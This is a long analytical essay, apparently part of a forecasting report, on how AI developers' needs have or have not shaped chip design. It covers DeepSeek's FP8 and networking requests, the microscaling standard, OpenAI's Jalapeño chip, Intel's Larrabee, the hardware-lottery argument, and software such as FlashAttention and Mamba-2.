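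Nvidia's Blackwell chips come close to what the developers wanted. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) worked out how eleven Nvidia GPUs do arithmetic by feeding them numbers for which different designs would give different answers. They then built software models of the chips and checked them against the real chips on millions of random inputs. They found that for FP8, the H100 and H200 keep 13 binary places, while the Blackwell B200 keeps 25, enough to get the example right.

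DeepSeek can't have caused this change. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, and DeepSeek was founded in 2023, when most of the design must already have been done. Nvidia may not have been responding to any complaints about FP8. Hopper already kept 25 places when adding FP16 products, so Nvidia could have used the same kind of adder for both formats.

Nvidia doesn't promise the extra precision on its main chips, either. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), Nvidia's manual lists the precision of Hopper's FP8 sums as between half and single, and doesn't specify it for the B200 or B300. The paper examines this precision for scientific computing, where emulating FP64 with short numbers requires exact sums up to about 16.8 million. The B200 managed this in a test, but Hopper's FP8 units can't. A change that suited AI training therefore also helped scientists,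 just as Nvidia was cutting the FP64 units they use.

FP8's narrow range caused DeepSeek's next difficulty. To compensate for it, developers divide a group of numbers by a scale factor before storing them, then multiply the results by that factor. DeepSeek used a separate factor for every 128 activations (the numbers passing through the network) and for every 128×128 block of weights. Hopper's tensor cores couldn't apply these factors, so the chip had to move each partial sum to its ordinary units, multiply it there and add it to the total. A layer with 7,168 inputs needs 56 of these transfers for each output.

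With these workarounds, DeepSeek's FP8 method lost less than 0.25% in accuracy compared with BF16 in tests on models of 16 billion and 230 billion weights. But the workarounds reduced speed, so Zhao and colleagues asked for tensor cores that could take the scale factors directly. They acknowledged that Blackwell already had such a feature, which supports a standard called microscaling. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) lists a microscaled FP8 mode among the chip's matrix instructions.

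### Networks and communication

The requests about networks were more ambitious. Each of DeepSeek's machines held eight GPUs. In practice, NVLink carried about 160 gigabytes a second from each GPU to others in the same machine, while each GPU's network card carried about 40 between machines. If a token's eight experts were on eight machines, the GPU had to send eight copies of the token over the slower network.

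DeepSeek reduced traffic between machines by changing the model so that each token could use experts on at most four machines. The GPU sent one copy of the token to each of those machines, and NVLink carried it to the chips holding the chosen experts. This at least halved the worst-case traffic between machines, but it restricted which combinations of experts the model could use.

Zhao and colleagues wanted chip companies to merge the two networks, with hardware that could forward data between them and remove duplicate copies. They also estimated how much a faster network would help when running the model. In their example, each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token travels to nine experts as about 7,000 one-byte numbers and returns as 7,000 two-byte numbers, so the chip moves about 6 million bytes per layer. At 50 gigabytes a second, that takes 121 microseconds.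 The system alternates between two batches to keep busy, which doubles the time per layer. With 61 layers, each user could get at most 67 tokens a second.

The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second for Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack, where NVLink runs at 900 gigabytes a second. The calculation leaves out network delays and any time spent waiting for arithmetic, so real systems are slower. Nvidia announced the rack in 2024, so it can't have been a response to DeepSeek. The rack also enlarges the fast network without merging it with the slower one.

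The closest match is in Jalapeño, an inference chip OpenAI announced in June 2026. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes a single network of up to 2,048 chips. Each chip can send 600 gigabytes a second to others in its rack of 128, and 200 gigabytes a second to other racks. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* adds that the whole network uses Ethernet and that the slower links between racks are meant for traffic between a model's experts. By DeepSeek's method of calculation, even those links would allow about 270 tokens a second.

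OpenAI had an architecture concept for Jalapeño in late 2024 and sent the finished design to the factory in November 2025. DeepSeek's paper came out between those dates, probably too late to inspire the plan. OpenAI also runs large models across many chips, so it could easily have found the same problem itself.

DeepSeek also wanted to free its GPUs from communication work. During training, up to 20 of the H800's 132 groups of processors (about 15%) forwarded tokens, added up the experts' results and converted number formats instead of running the model itself. Zhao and colleagues asked for a separate processor to do this work.

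Google and Amazon had already built something similar. Google was using the SparseCore to combine results from many TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium2, released in 2024, has separate cores for exchanging data between chips. Nvidia's network switches have been able to add up results since the Hopper generation, but that is only part of what DeepSeek asked for. Jalapeño has a dedicated network for common exchanges between its own cores, though this solves the problem only within a chip, not between machines.

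One of DeepSeek's requests seems to have gone unmet. DeepSeek invented an 8-bit format called LogFMT, which stores the logarithms of a group of numbers and spaces its available values evenly between the smallest and the largest. LogFMT was more accurate than FP8 at the same length, but converting numbers to and from it could add 50 to 100% to communication time. DeepSeek therefore dropped it and asked for hardware that could do the conversion. Khattak and Mikaitis's list of Blackwell's floating-point formats contains nothing like LogFMT.

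Chip designers made some of the changes DeepSeek wanted, but they had started on all of those before the paper came out. Some were in products that had been on sale for years. For example, Zhao and colleagues asked for a fast link between the GPU and the main processor, but Nvidia and IBM had built one for the Summit supercomputer in 2018.

The paper is still useful to a forecaster because it describes problems that several design teams had independently thought worth solving. It is weaker evidence of steering than Carmack's email to Nvidia, which at least reached an engineer three years before the feature appeared. A fairer test would use chips whose design began after May 2025, which should appear from mid-2027 if they take the usual two to three years.

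### A standard for short numbers

Microscaling comes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm wrote the specification, which the group released in September 2023. Meta and Microsoft buy huge numbers of chips to run AI models, while most of the others sell chips or chip designs. Microsoft had already used a related idea in Brainwave, a system for running neural networks on reprogrammable chips, so at least one AI developer involved needed the feature before it was standard.

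In a microscaling format, 32 neighbouring numbers share one scale factor, which must be a power of two. The shortest version, MXFP4, uses FP4 numbers, which can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, ignoring the sign. The software chooses a factor that brings the largest number in the block near the top of this range. If the largest is 0.70, a factor of 1/8 works well, because 0.70 divided by 1/8 is 5.6. Five numbers from such a block would come out as follows:

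| Original | Divided by 1/8 | Nearest FP4 value | Multiplied by 1/8 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.60 | 6 | 0.75 |
| −0.36 | −2.88 | −3 | −0.375 |
| 0.12 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The results are rough but usable. If the whole layer shared one factor and a weight elsewhere in it was 45, the factor would have to be 8, and all five numbers in the table would become zero. When each small block of 32 weights has its own factor, a very large weight makes only the other 31 less accurate.

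The factor takes 8 bits, so a block needs 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. Applying the factor takes little computation because multiplying by a power of two only changes the exponent.

The standard has spread quickly. Blackwell and Jalapeño both support it, and OpenAI tested Jalapeño on MXFP4 versions of two outside models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek, which had earlier asked for hardware to suit its software, has also adapted its software to the standard. It trained V3.1, released in August 2025, with power-of-two scale factors for compatibility with microscaling.

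Chipmakers can ignore Microscaling more easily than they could ignore Direct3D 10, because a chip without it can still run AI models in other formats. Nvidia also promotes its own alternative, NVFP4, in which every 16 numbers share a more precise scale factor. Khattak and Mikaitis point out that the Open Compute Project standardises the formats but not the arithmetic. Two chips can therefore read the same block and add up the products differently, so the standard would not have given DeepSeek the more precise sums it wanted.

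### A chip designed by an AI developer

Developers who want more control can design the chip themselves. OpenAI (2026) says it designed Jalapeño "from scratch" for inference with large language models. Broadcom turned the architecture into finished circuits and supplied the networking, and the manufacturer Celestica works on the boards and racks.

OpenAI's workload explains several of Jalapeño's features better than a wish for any cheap AI chip does. A language model first processes the user's prompt, many tokens at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates its answer token by token, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Throughout, it stores data about every token so far in the KV cache. Jalapeño divides its cores and memory into slices and gives each slice of cores quick access to its own slice of memory, so the weights and KV cache can stay close to the cores that use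 them.

Some operators use one group of chips for reading and another for writing. OpenAI decided against this because the balance between the two keeps changing. If an operator assigns 40 chips to reading and 60 to writing, and reading then grows to 60% of the work, the reading chips limit output to two-thirds of what 100 flexible chips could produce, and about 33 writing chips sit idle. Game chips with separate units for corners and pixels had the same problem, and OpenAI chose much the same solution as the designers of unified shaders.

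Shan and colleagues say that press coverage was wrong to describe Jalapeño as specialised for OpenAI's models. OpenAI knew its workload well, including that it would change. *AI+HW 2035*, a position paper by Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), describes this as a general problem for designers, who optimise future chips for current programs because AI changes within months and hardware takes years. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, is one of the paper's many co-authors.

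OpenAI sacrificed speed in the MXFP8 number format. Tom's Hardware gives the chip's speed as 13.4 quadrillion operations a second in MXFP4 and 3.4 quadrillion in MXFP8, a fourfold difference instead of the usual twofold one. Tom's Hardware doubts that MXFP4 is precise enough for training, but Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip isn't meant for training and that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia for that.

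The chip also does well on models that OpenAI didn't design it for. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that on GPT-OSS, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's Blackwell systems and finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), none of these models was designed together with the chip. The gains are therefore less likely to come from software adapting to the hardware, although engineers did write new code for each model.

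Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the figures. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, which are easier to handle than the long, many-step jobs of AI agents. The comparison with Blackwell also favors Jalapeño, which uses a newer generation of memory. Compared with early published results for Nvidia's Rubin, which also has the newer memory, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt but about the same number per dollar. Rubin's results included speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. Jalapeño was tested without it, so it has room to improve.

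### Nine months, and what AI did

OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. According to ServeTheHome's report of a talk by OpenAI's engineers, the nine months began with the first circuit code, which describes the chip's logic in detail. The architecture concept came earlier, in late 2024. Shan and colleagues count from the first hiring in mid-2024 and put the total at about 16 months, the same figure Peddie gives in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*.

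These are all fast for a company's first chip, but a forecast should also count the time after tape-out. OpenAI plans to install the first chips by the end of 2026, two and a half years after it began, which is already within the two to three years that Jouppi and colleagues give for accelerators in general. Shan and colleagues expect most of the early production to come late in 2027.

OpenAI's models explored alternative circuits, shortened the cycle of testing and correcting the design, and improved the arithmetic units. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Ho described assigning hundreds of AI agents to check the design, get signals to arrive on time and save chip area. He also said that this was much less straightforward than having AI write ordinary software. ServeTheHome reports that the team was still making major changes on the day it froze the circuit code.

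It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI. All About Circuits reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC the time saved was "very surprising to us". But OpenAI also had plenty of money, an experienced team and Broadcom's help, and nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

The savings in area are easier to interpret. OpenAI says AI made the matrix unit 10% smaller than the human engineers' version. If matrix units took up 40% of the die (an illustrative figure), this would free 4% of the die, more than enough for the 3% feature in the earlier example. Using AI this way is a form of technology-push, because it makes room for features without determining whom the chip is for.

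Google's AI system AlphaChip has helped arrange blocks of circuits on several generations of the company's TPU chips, though outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than existing tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that its AlphaEvolve system had found unnecessary bits in a TPU arithmetic circuit and that Google would use the simplified version in a future chip. Anthropic plans to use AI to check chip designs, and SiliconANGLE describes a job advertisement for work on simulations in which Claude would learn to test new chips.

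AI also influenced Jalapeño's design in a more unusual way. OpenAI expected AI to write much of the chip's software, so it could choose a design that gives programmers more control but also more work. A program must specify where data goes and when cores exchange it, and to run fast, it must fetch data just before the cores need it. Shan and colleagues think this would be tedious for people to get right but manageable for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. With Codex's help, OpenAI got the three test models running well within two months. On selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

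### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The people who build Google's Gemini models and the people who build its TPUs work for the same company, so Google doesn't need to publish requests or hire a chip designer. Google says that DeepMind's researchers tell the TPU engineers directly what they need. This is probably the most direct way for an AI developer to influence a chip's design, but it is also one of the hardest to study from outside. In the well-documented cases, BF16 and the SparseCore, Google's engineers describe the needs of Google's software in general, so these accounts don't show what DeepMind in particular asked for.

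Anthropic's influence is even harder to judge. The company has no chip of its own yet and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and other chips. In September 2023 Amazon and Anthropic said they would develop future versions of Trainium together. That was early enough to affect Trainium3, which went on sale in December 2025, but the companies don't seem to have named any feature that Anthropic requested.

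Anthropic's deal with Google and Broadcom is weaker evidence that AI developers specify chips. ARY News' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had signed a long-term deal with Google and Broadcom, which helps design TPUs. A large order gives Anthropic influence if Google wants to keep it as a customer, but placing one doesn't mean Anthropic specifies the chips.

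Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was hiring its own chip designers, who would develop hardware and models together. Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* describes the work as at an early stage. According to SiliconANGLE, an off-the-shelf chip may have slightly more or less memory than a model needs, and designing the two together avoids this mismatch.

### Motives other than the workload

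AI developers have reasons to make their own chips even if Nvidia's suit them perfectly. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) lists more computing capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia as reasons. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* adds that the chip gives OpenAI leverage in negotiations with Nvidia and other suppliers. Anthropic was responding to a shortage of chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*.

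Price may explain a good part of Jalapeño's advantage. Shan and colleagues say that some of the saving comes from paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, and one supplier charges $40,000 for it while another charges $20,000. A developer who switches to the second supplier gets twice as many of the same chip for the same money. Work per dollar is therefore weak evidence of whether software demand improved the design. Work per watt is better evidence, because the supplier's margin doesn't affect it.

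These motives explain why OpenAI wanted its own chip better than they explain the chip's design. A company that wanted only bargaining power could have ordered a fairly conventional accelerator. It would have had little reason to tie each group of cores to its own memory, or to connect 2,048 chips in a network meant partly for traffic between experts.

Supply did influence the design in one respect. Shan and colleagues report that electricity limits OpenAI's data centres more than money or floor space does, so the company designed Jalapeño to do as much as possible per watt. The chip is rated at 700 watts, compared with 1,200 for the Nvidia GB200 in OpenAI's tests. A developer with the same models and plenty of electricity might have ordered a hotter, faster chip.

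## Where software demand failed to set the design

OpenAI could specify Jalapeño because it was going to buy the chips. In the mid-2000s, Intel gave a few game programmers a comparable say over a graphics chip called Larrabee, even though they would make up only a handful of its customers. These programmers worked alongside the chip's architects, whereas Carmack had sent chip companies requests from outside. Intel still cancelled the graphics card before selling any.

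### Programmers beside the architects

Graphics chips were then only partly programmable. Developers wrote the shaders, but fixed-function circuits, which can do only one job, handled several of the surrounding steps. These included rasterisation, which works out which pixels a triangle covers, and blending, which mixes a new colour with the one already stored for a pixel. A developer who wanted a new kind of blending had to wait for a new chip and a new version of the API.

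Intel wanted Larrabee to do most of these steps in software. *Larrabee* (Seiler, Carmean and colleagues, 2008) describes a chip with many small cores based on Intel's old Pentium processor. The cores ran x86, the instruction set (list of basic operations) of Intel's PC processors, plus instructions for working on 16 numbers at once.

AnandTech's *A Tribute to Michael Abrash* reports that Intel hired Abrash, who had worked on Quake at id Software, to help define the new instructions. Intel's engineers had written earlier additions to x86 themselves, at the request of software companies, but those additions had never fully satisfied game developers. Tom Forsyth, another graphics programmer on the project, was proud of the work and wrote in *Larrabee information*, "It's not every programmer that gets to design their own instruction set."

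Intel's Larrabee project seems to have started with a request, but Intel also had its own reasons to build the chip. Apoptosis, in a forum post titled *Programming Legend Mike Abrash Speaks Larrabee*, summarises an article in which Abrash traced the project to a simple request made to an Intel engineer at a games conference. At the same time, GPUs were taking a growing share of what PC makers spent on chips, at the expense of Intel's processors, according to a history published by the IEEE Computer Society.

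Larrabee's unusual use of software for rasterisation came from a hardware architect at Intel, Eric Sprangle, and the programmers at first argued against it. In *Rasterization on Larrabee*, an article sponsored by Intel, Abrash (2009) recalls that he and Forsyth were sure the chip needed a hardware rasteriser, because software had always been much slower. Sprangle kept asking whether software could do the job. When the two programmers eventually sat down to prove with code that it couldn't, they found that it could come close enough.

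Their method starts with a square of 64 by 64 pixels, divides it into 16 blocks and tests all 16 at once against the triangle's edges. In Abrash's example, the triangle touches only one block. The chip divides that block into 16 smaller ones, finds that the triangle touches five of them, and tests the 16 pixels in each of those five. This takes 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 rounds of tests, while testing every pixel in the square would take 256.

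Seiler and colleagues supported the choice of small cores by comparing an ordinary PC processor with a test design that was similar to Larrabee and used about the same chip area and power as the PC processor.

| | PC processor | Test design |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 2 | 10 |
| Instructions per clock cycle for a single program thread | 4 | 2 |
| Vector operations per clock cycle, whole chip | 8 | 160 |

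Giving up half the speed on a single thread for 20 times the throughput is a good trade when there is enough parallel work, and graphics has plenty. Doing the work in software also avoids idle circuits. This is the same argument as the one for unified shaders, but applied to nearly the whole chip.

Intel used dedicated hardware for texture filtering, which blends neighbouring texels, because software would have taken 12 to 40 times as long. The 2008 results for the remaining work, done in software, looked promising. In simulations, about 25 cores running at 1 GHz could keep Gears of War at 60 frames a second on a 1600 by 1200 screen, and about 10 could do the same for Half-Life 2: Episode Two. But the simulations did not establish how much electricity a finished card would need to keep up with its rivals.

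### Why Intel never sold the card

In December 2009 Intel announced that Larrabee's chip and software were behind schedule and that the first version would go only to software developers. The following May, Smith (2010) reported in *Intel Kills Larrabee GPU* that Intel had dropped its plans for a graphics card, at least in the short term. Smith wrote that Intel did so because Larrabee couldn't compete in games written for DirectX and OpenGL.

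People who worked on the project disagree about how badly it failed and why. Matt Pharr, who worked on graphics software at Intel, recalls that hardware architects told developers they could just recompile their existing programs. But a program that didn't use the 16-wide vector units ran at a sixteenth of the chip's potential speed, and Intel had no good tool for using them outside graphics shaders. Abrash and a few others were happy to write the vector instructions by hand, which may have reassured the architects. Pharr calls "building programmable hardware that only 5 people in the world can program" a losing strategy.

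But Pharr doesn't think this is why the graphics card failed. He blames late hardware, a late software rasteriser and a market that was turning to laptops and phones, where Larrabee's lower power efficiency was a serious handicap.

In a 2016 blog post quoted by Lilly in *Larrabee GPU designer is joining Intel's graphics team under Raja Koduri*, Forsyth called Larrabee "a pretty huge success". He argued that Intel had mainly wanted a powerful chip that was easy to program, and that graphics was a lower priority. He admitted that the project had failed at graphics, but blamed this mostly on time and politics. According to PC Perspective's summary, Larrabee ran DirectX 11 as an ordinary program and could run hundreds of games.

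Both men accept that Larrabee was late, so the main dispute is whether an on-time version could have competed. Thomas Piazza, Intel's head of graphics architecture, supports Pharr. PC Perspective's *Intel admits Larabee was 'impractical' and power hungry* (2010) reports him saying that doing everything in software had hurt performance per watt. He thought a rasteriser should be a fixed circuit because it takes up so little area. In 2011 the Nvidia researchers Samuli Laine and Tero Karras tested an all-software graphics pipeline on an Nvidia chip and found it two to eight times slower than the chip's graphics hardware. That chip wasn't designed for all-software graphics, so Larrabee might have done better.

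Other explanations are harder to check. The blog Perils of Parallel (2010), discussing a talk Forsyth gave at Stanford that January, blamed memory bandwidth and, probably, the cost of the software. Intel's best-known public speed test doesn't help much because it measured matrix multiplication on a slightly overclocked chip rather than game performance.

On graphics, Pharr's account seems stronger. Running hundreds of games shows that Larrabee was compatible, but buyers also compare speed, price and electricity use. Being late would have made any inefficiency worse. If rival chips double in speed every two years, a card that would have matched them on time will be about 30% slower than they are if it ships a year late.

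The games that people already owned were probably as big an obstacle as the delay. They used DirectX or OpenGL, so Larrabee had to do in software what its rivals did in circuits. Its flexibility would have helped mainly in games written specially for it, and studios had little reason to write those before many players owned the card. 3Dlabs had faced the same difficulty with its virtual textures. Software demand did affect Larrabee's fate, but it came from existing games, while the programmers who advised Intel were thinking about future ones. These programmers were lead users in von Hippel's sense, but they were willing to write vector code by hand, which made them a poor guide to what other developers would want.

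Intel sold the second version of Larrabee as the Xeon Phi, a coprocessor for scientific computing on supercomputers. Forsyth said that this was the same chip, with its texture units and video port still on the die but unused, according to a post quoted by the forum user yjfy (2022) in *Feast of Intel Larrabee*. Intel later added AVX-512, a descendant of Larrabee's instruction set, to some of its ordinary processors. Intel had told AnandTech that fewer than 5% of Larrabee's new instructions were specific to graphics, which helps explain why they were so easy to reuse. The general-purpose features included loading 16 numbers at once from scattered addresses, and masks that let an instruction skip some of the 16. Game programmers therefore had a lasting effect on Intel's chips, though mainly on those bought for work other than game graphics.

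### Sweeney's forecast

Intel and Tim Sweeney of Epic Games both expected fixed graphics circuits to disappear. In *Larrabee* (Carmean, 2008), the chip's chief architect presented GPUs as moving from fixed-function to partly programmable to fully programmable designs. Sweeney had predicted in 1999 that by 2006 or 2007 ordinary processors would be fast enough to make separate 3D chips a waste of silicon.

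When that didn't happen, Sweeney postponed his prediction. He told Ars Technica in 2008 that in the next console generation he expected Epic to write all its rendering code in a general-purpose language such as C++ or CUDA, without DirectX or OpenGL. The next year he gave a talk called "The End of the GPU Roadmap".

The next consoles, the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One, came out in 2013 with AMD graphics chips that still had rasterisers and texture units, as did the chips in their 2020 successors. Games continued to use graphics APIs, and in 2018 Nvidia even added a new kind of fixed-function circuit, for ray tracing.

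Sweeney was partly right about rasterisation. Nanite, a system in Epic's Unreal Engine 5, rasterises most small triangles in software running on the GPU. Hardware rasterisers work on small groups of pixels, so they do unnecessary work on triangles about one pixel in size. Nanite sends larger triangles to the hardware, which still rasterises them faster.

A circuit can therefore be worth keeping even after software takes over much of its work. Under Agarwal and Levy's rule, a rasteriser that takes up 1% of a chip is worth keeping if it makes the average game at least 1% faster. Sweeney had a good idea of what programmers could do with more general chips, but his forecast also depended on how little area the fixed circuits took up, which was easier for Piazza to judge.

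### The hardware lottery

Chips also affect which software people write. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, who made the best-known argument about this, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker argues that because a new chip costs tens of millions of dollars to develop, researchers treat existing chips as fixed. They try more ideas that run quickly on those chips, and do less to test and improve the ones that run slowly. Chip designers then optimise for the ideas that have caught on, because those have paying customers, and this makes unusual ideas even slower by comparison.

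Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1980s and convolutional networks by 1989, but didn't widely accept deep networks until more than 20 years later. She attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which do few calculations at once and so were poorly suited to large matrix multiplications. Cireşan and colleagues' digit experiment supports this, since they set a record in 2010 with an old algorithm and a gaming graphics card.

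Besides faster chips, AlexNet needed ImageNet's million or so labelled photographs, which didn't exist in the 1990s. It also used newer training techniques. Faster chips in 1995 would probably have shortened the delay, but it's hard to say by how much.

Some of Hooker's other cases are weaker. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but couldn't get parts made accurately enough to build it. This shows that an idea may have to wait for technology, but no worse idea won because it suited the machines of the time. Hooker also argues that Lisp and Prolog, the languages that most AI researchers learned until the 1990s, favoured symbolic reasoning programs over neural networks. That is plausible, but John McCarthy had created Lisp for symbolic AI, so the language was partly a result of the preference it is supposed to explain.

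The most relevant modern case is capsule networks, image-recognition networks designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. This is good evidence that the chips made an unusual idea hard to study, but it doesn't show that capsule networks would have succeeded on suitable chips. Hooker acknowledges that this is hard to find out without building such a chip.

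The lottery metaphor may also exaggerate how arbitrary the winning hardware is. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices uses each number 4,096 times, and fetching a number takes far more time and energy than multiplying it. Almost any chip built from current technology would therefore favour methods that reuse data, whether or not gamers had paid for its development. Matrix multiplication probably succeeded partly because of this physical advantage and partly because it suited the GPUs that happened to exist.

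### Two methods rewritten for the GPU

Researchers can also make a good idea run better by rewriting the program, and two examples from language models show how much this can help. The first is attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the others and takes a weighted average of their information. Comparing 4,096 tokens produces about 16.8 million scores, which take up 34 megabytes in a 16-bit format, and a layer does this many times in parallel. Each group of processors on an A100 GPU has only 192 kilobytes of fast memory, so the usual program wrote the scores to the GPU's main memory and read them back for each of the next steps.

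FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids storing the full set of scores. It processes the tokens in blocks small enough for the fast memory and keeps only running totals. For example, if the first block has two tokens with weights 2 and 3 and values 10 and 20, the program keeps the total weight, 5, and the weighted sum, 2 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 80. If the second block has one token with weight 5 and value 30, the totals become 10 and 230, and the weighted average is 230 / 10 = 23. An ordinary program would get the same answer but would have to keep all the weights until the end.

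During training, FlashAttention recalculates attention scores instead of saving them. Dao and colleagues measured the effect on attention in a medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2 running on an A100.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

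The new version did 13% more arithmetic but was 5.7 times as fast. At the growth rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, memory bandwidth would take about eight and a half years to improve that much. Whole models sped up less, because attention is only part of the work. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast, while BERT, an older language model, trained 15% faster than the existing speed record.

Mamba-2, published by Dao and Albert Gu in 2024, changed the model's mathematics, which FlashAttention had left unchanged. Its predecessor, Mamba, keeps a summary of the text so far instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The summary consists of many numbers, and for each token Mamba shrinks the old numbers and adds new information. Doubling the length of the text therefore only doubles the work, whereas it quadruples the number of scores in attention. But Mamba's updates ran on the GPU's ordinary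 units rather than its tensor cores, which are 16 times as fast on an A100.

A single matrix multiplication can replace the step-by-step updates. Suppose one number in the summary starts at zero, and each step halves it and then adds the next input. With inputs 4, 2 and 6, the results are 4, then 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 6 = 8. The last result also equals ¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 + 1 × 6, so multiplying the inputs by a matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (½, 1, 0) and (¼, ½, 1) gives all three results at once.

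In Mamba, the numbers in a summary could shrink at different rates, and each rate would need its own matrix. Dao and Gu made all the numbers in a summary shrink at the same rate, so one matrix is enough. That rate can still vary from token to token. Mamba-2 cuts the text into chunks, uses tensor cores within each chunk, and passes only the summaries from one chunk to the next. This made the central calculation two to eight times as fast and let Dao and Gu use summaries at least four times as large.

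Dao and Gu gave up some of the model's flexibility to fit the chip, much as DeepSeek did when it limited each token to four machines. In their tests, Mamba-2 was at least as good as Mamba for the same training time, so the larger summaries seem to have made up for the loss. Someone who saw only the finished model might reasonably conclude that tensor cores were an excellent choice for it, even though the model was designed to fit them.

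### Chips that came before their software

Nvidia announced Volta, the first design with tensor cores, in May 2017, and Google researchers published the Transformer in June. Nvidia must have settled Volta's design well before then, so it can't have designed tensor cores for the Transformer.

The Transformer's designers didn't design it for tensor cores either. They trained it on eight of Nvidia's earlier P100 chips, which had none. They did want a model that suited parallel hardware, and criticized older recurrent networks for having to process words in order. Tensor cores suited the Transformer because Nvidia and Google were both working with neural networks built on matrix multiplication.

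Diffusion models, a later case, generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it over tens or hundreds of steps. An influential version appeared in 2020, the same year as Nvidia's A100. In *Vision-centric generative AI models*, a review of image-generating models and the chips that run them, Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026) point out that Nvidia didn't design the A100 for diffusion models, although these models benefited from its faster tensor cores and memory.

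Tselepi and colleagues argue that hardware designers have repeatedly responded to kinds of AI model that were already established. They repeat an argument from earlier work that investing in specialised hardware makes sense only if people expect its use to last more than three years. Developing the chip takes another two to three years, so a company that started designing for diffusion models in 2020 would have had its chip in 2022 or 2023, and would have needed the same kind of model to remain popular until at least 2025.

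Diffusion models remained popular, but by 2023 researchers were replacing the convolutional networks used in the early ones with Transformers. A chip specialised for those convolutional networks might have arrived just as researchers were moving away from them, while a chip designed for fast matrix multiplication could run both kinds. Designers therefore have good reason to respond to what many models have in common and ignore what is new in the latest one.

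The review's evidence is mostly a timeline, and parts of it fit the argument badly. If the A100 suited diffusion models without anyone designing it for them, hardware wasn't simply following software demand. Model developers also took hardware into account. Tselepi and colleagues describe how latent diffusion models first compress each image, which greatly reduces the calculations in every step.

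They also repeat a well-known comparison in which 4 GPUs did the work of Google's 16,000 CPU cores. Coates and colleagues used 12 GPUs, so each GPU replaced only a third as many cores as claimed.

### Telling cause from effect

Chips and software influence each other in a feedback loop, and attention is a recent example. Attention turns scores into weights by calculating an exponential for each score. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion FP16 matrix operations a second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. A typical attention step has 512 matrix operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix operations. The B200 more than doubled matrix speed, which would make the two times roughly equal if exponential speed stayed the same. Nvidia then doubled the speed of exponentials for attention on the B300.

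This is steering in one sense, but exponentials became a bottleneck only because tensor cores had made the surrounding operations so fast, and that speed was one reason developers kept using attention.

It is hard to tell from the results of such a loop how much each side affected the other. Suppose that over several years the share of AI software that relies on matrix multiplication and the share of chip area used for it both rise by 12 percentage points. The invented figures below give three possible explanations. An effect of 0.5 means that a one-point rise on one side causes a half-point rise on the other.

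| | Software drives chips | Chips drive software | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of software on chips | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of chips on software | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rise in software from other causes | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Rise in chip area from other causes | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Total rise in each | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Later rise in chip area if new research moves software by 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |

All three explanations fit the past equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts. Knowing whether the chip or the software came first doesn't necessarily show which explanation is right. A chip feature can appear before the demand that caused it, because designers try to predict what people will run in three years. Large developers often know what chips are coming, so software can also appear before the chip it was written for.

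A natural experiment would help by changing either chips or software demand for reasons unrelated to the other. Factory problems sometimes delay a chip without affecting what developers want. If a method that the chip supports also spreads later than expected, the chip was probably helping to drive it. A surprise discovery can instead change what developers want for reasons unrelated to chips. Researchers could use diffusion models to test whether such a change affects chip design. They would compare chips whose designs were final before 2020 with chips begun afterwards, and look for changes that helped diffusion models but not language models.

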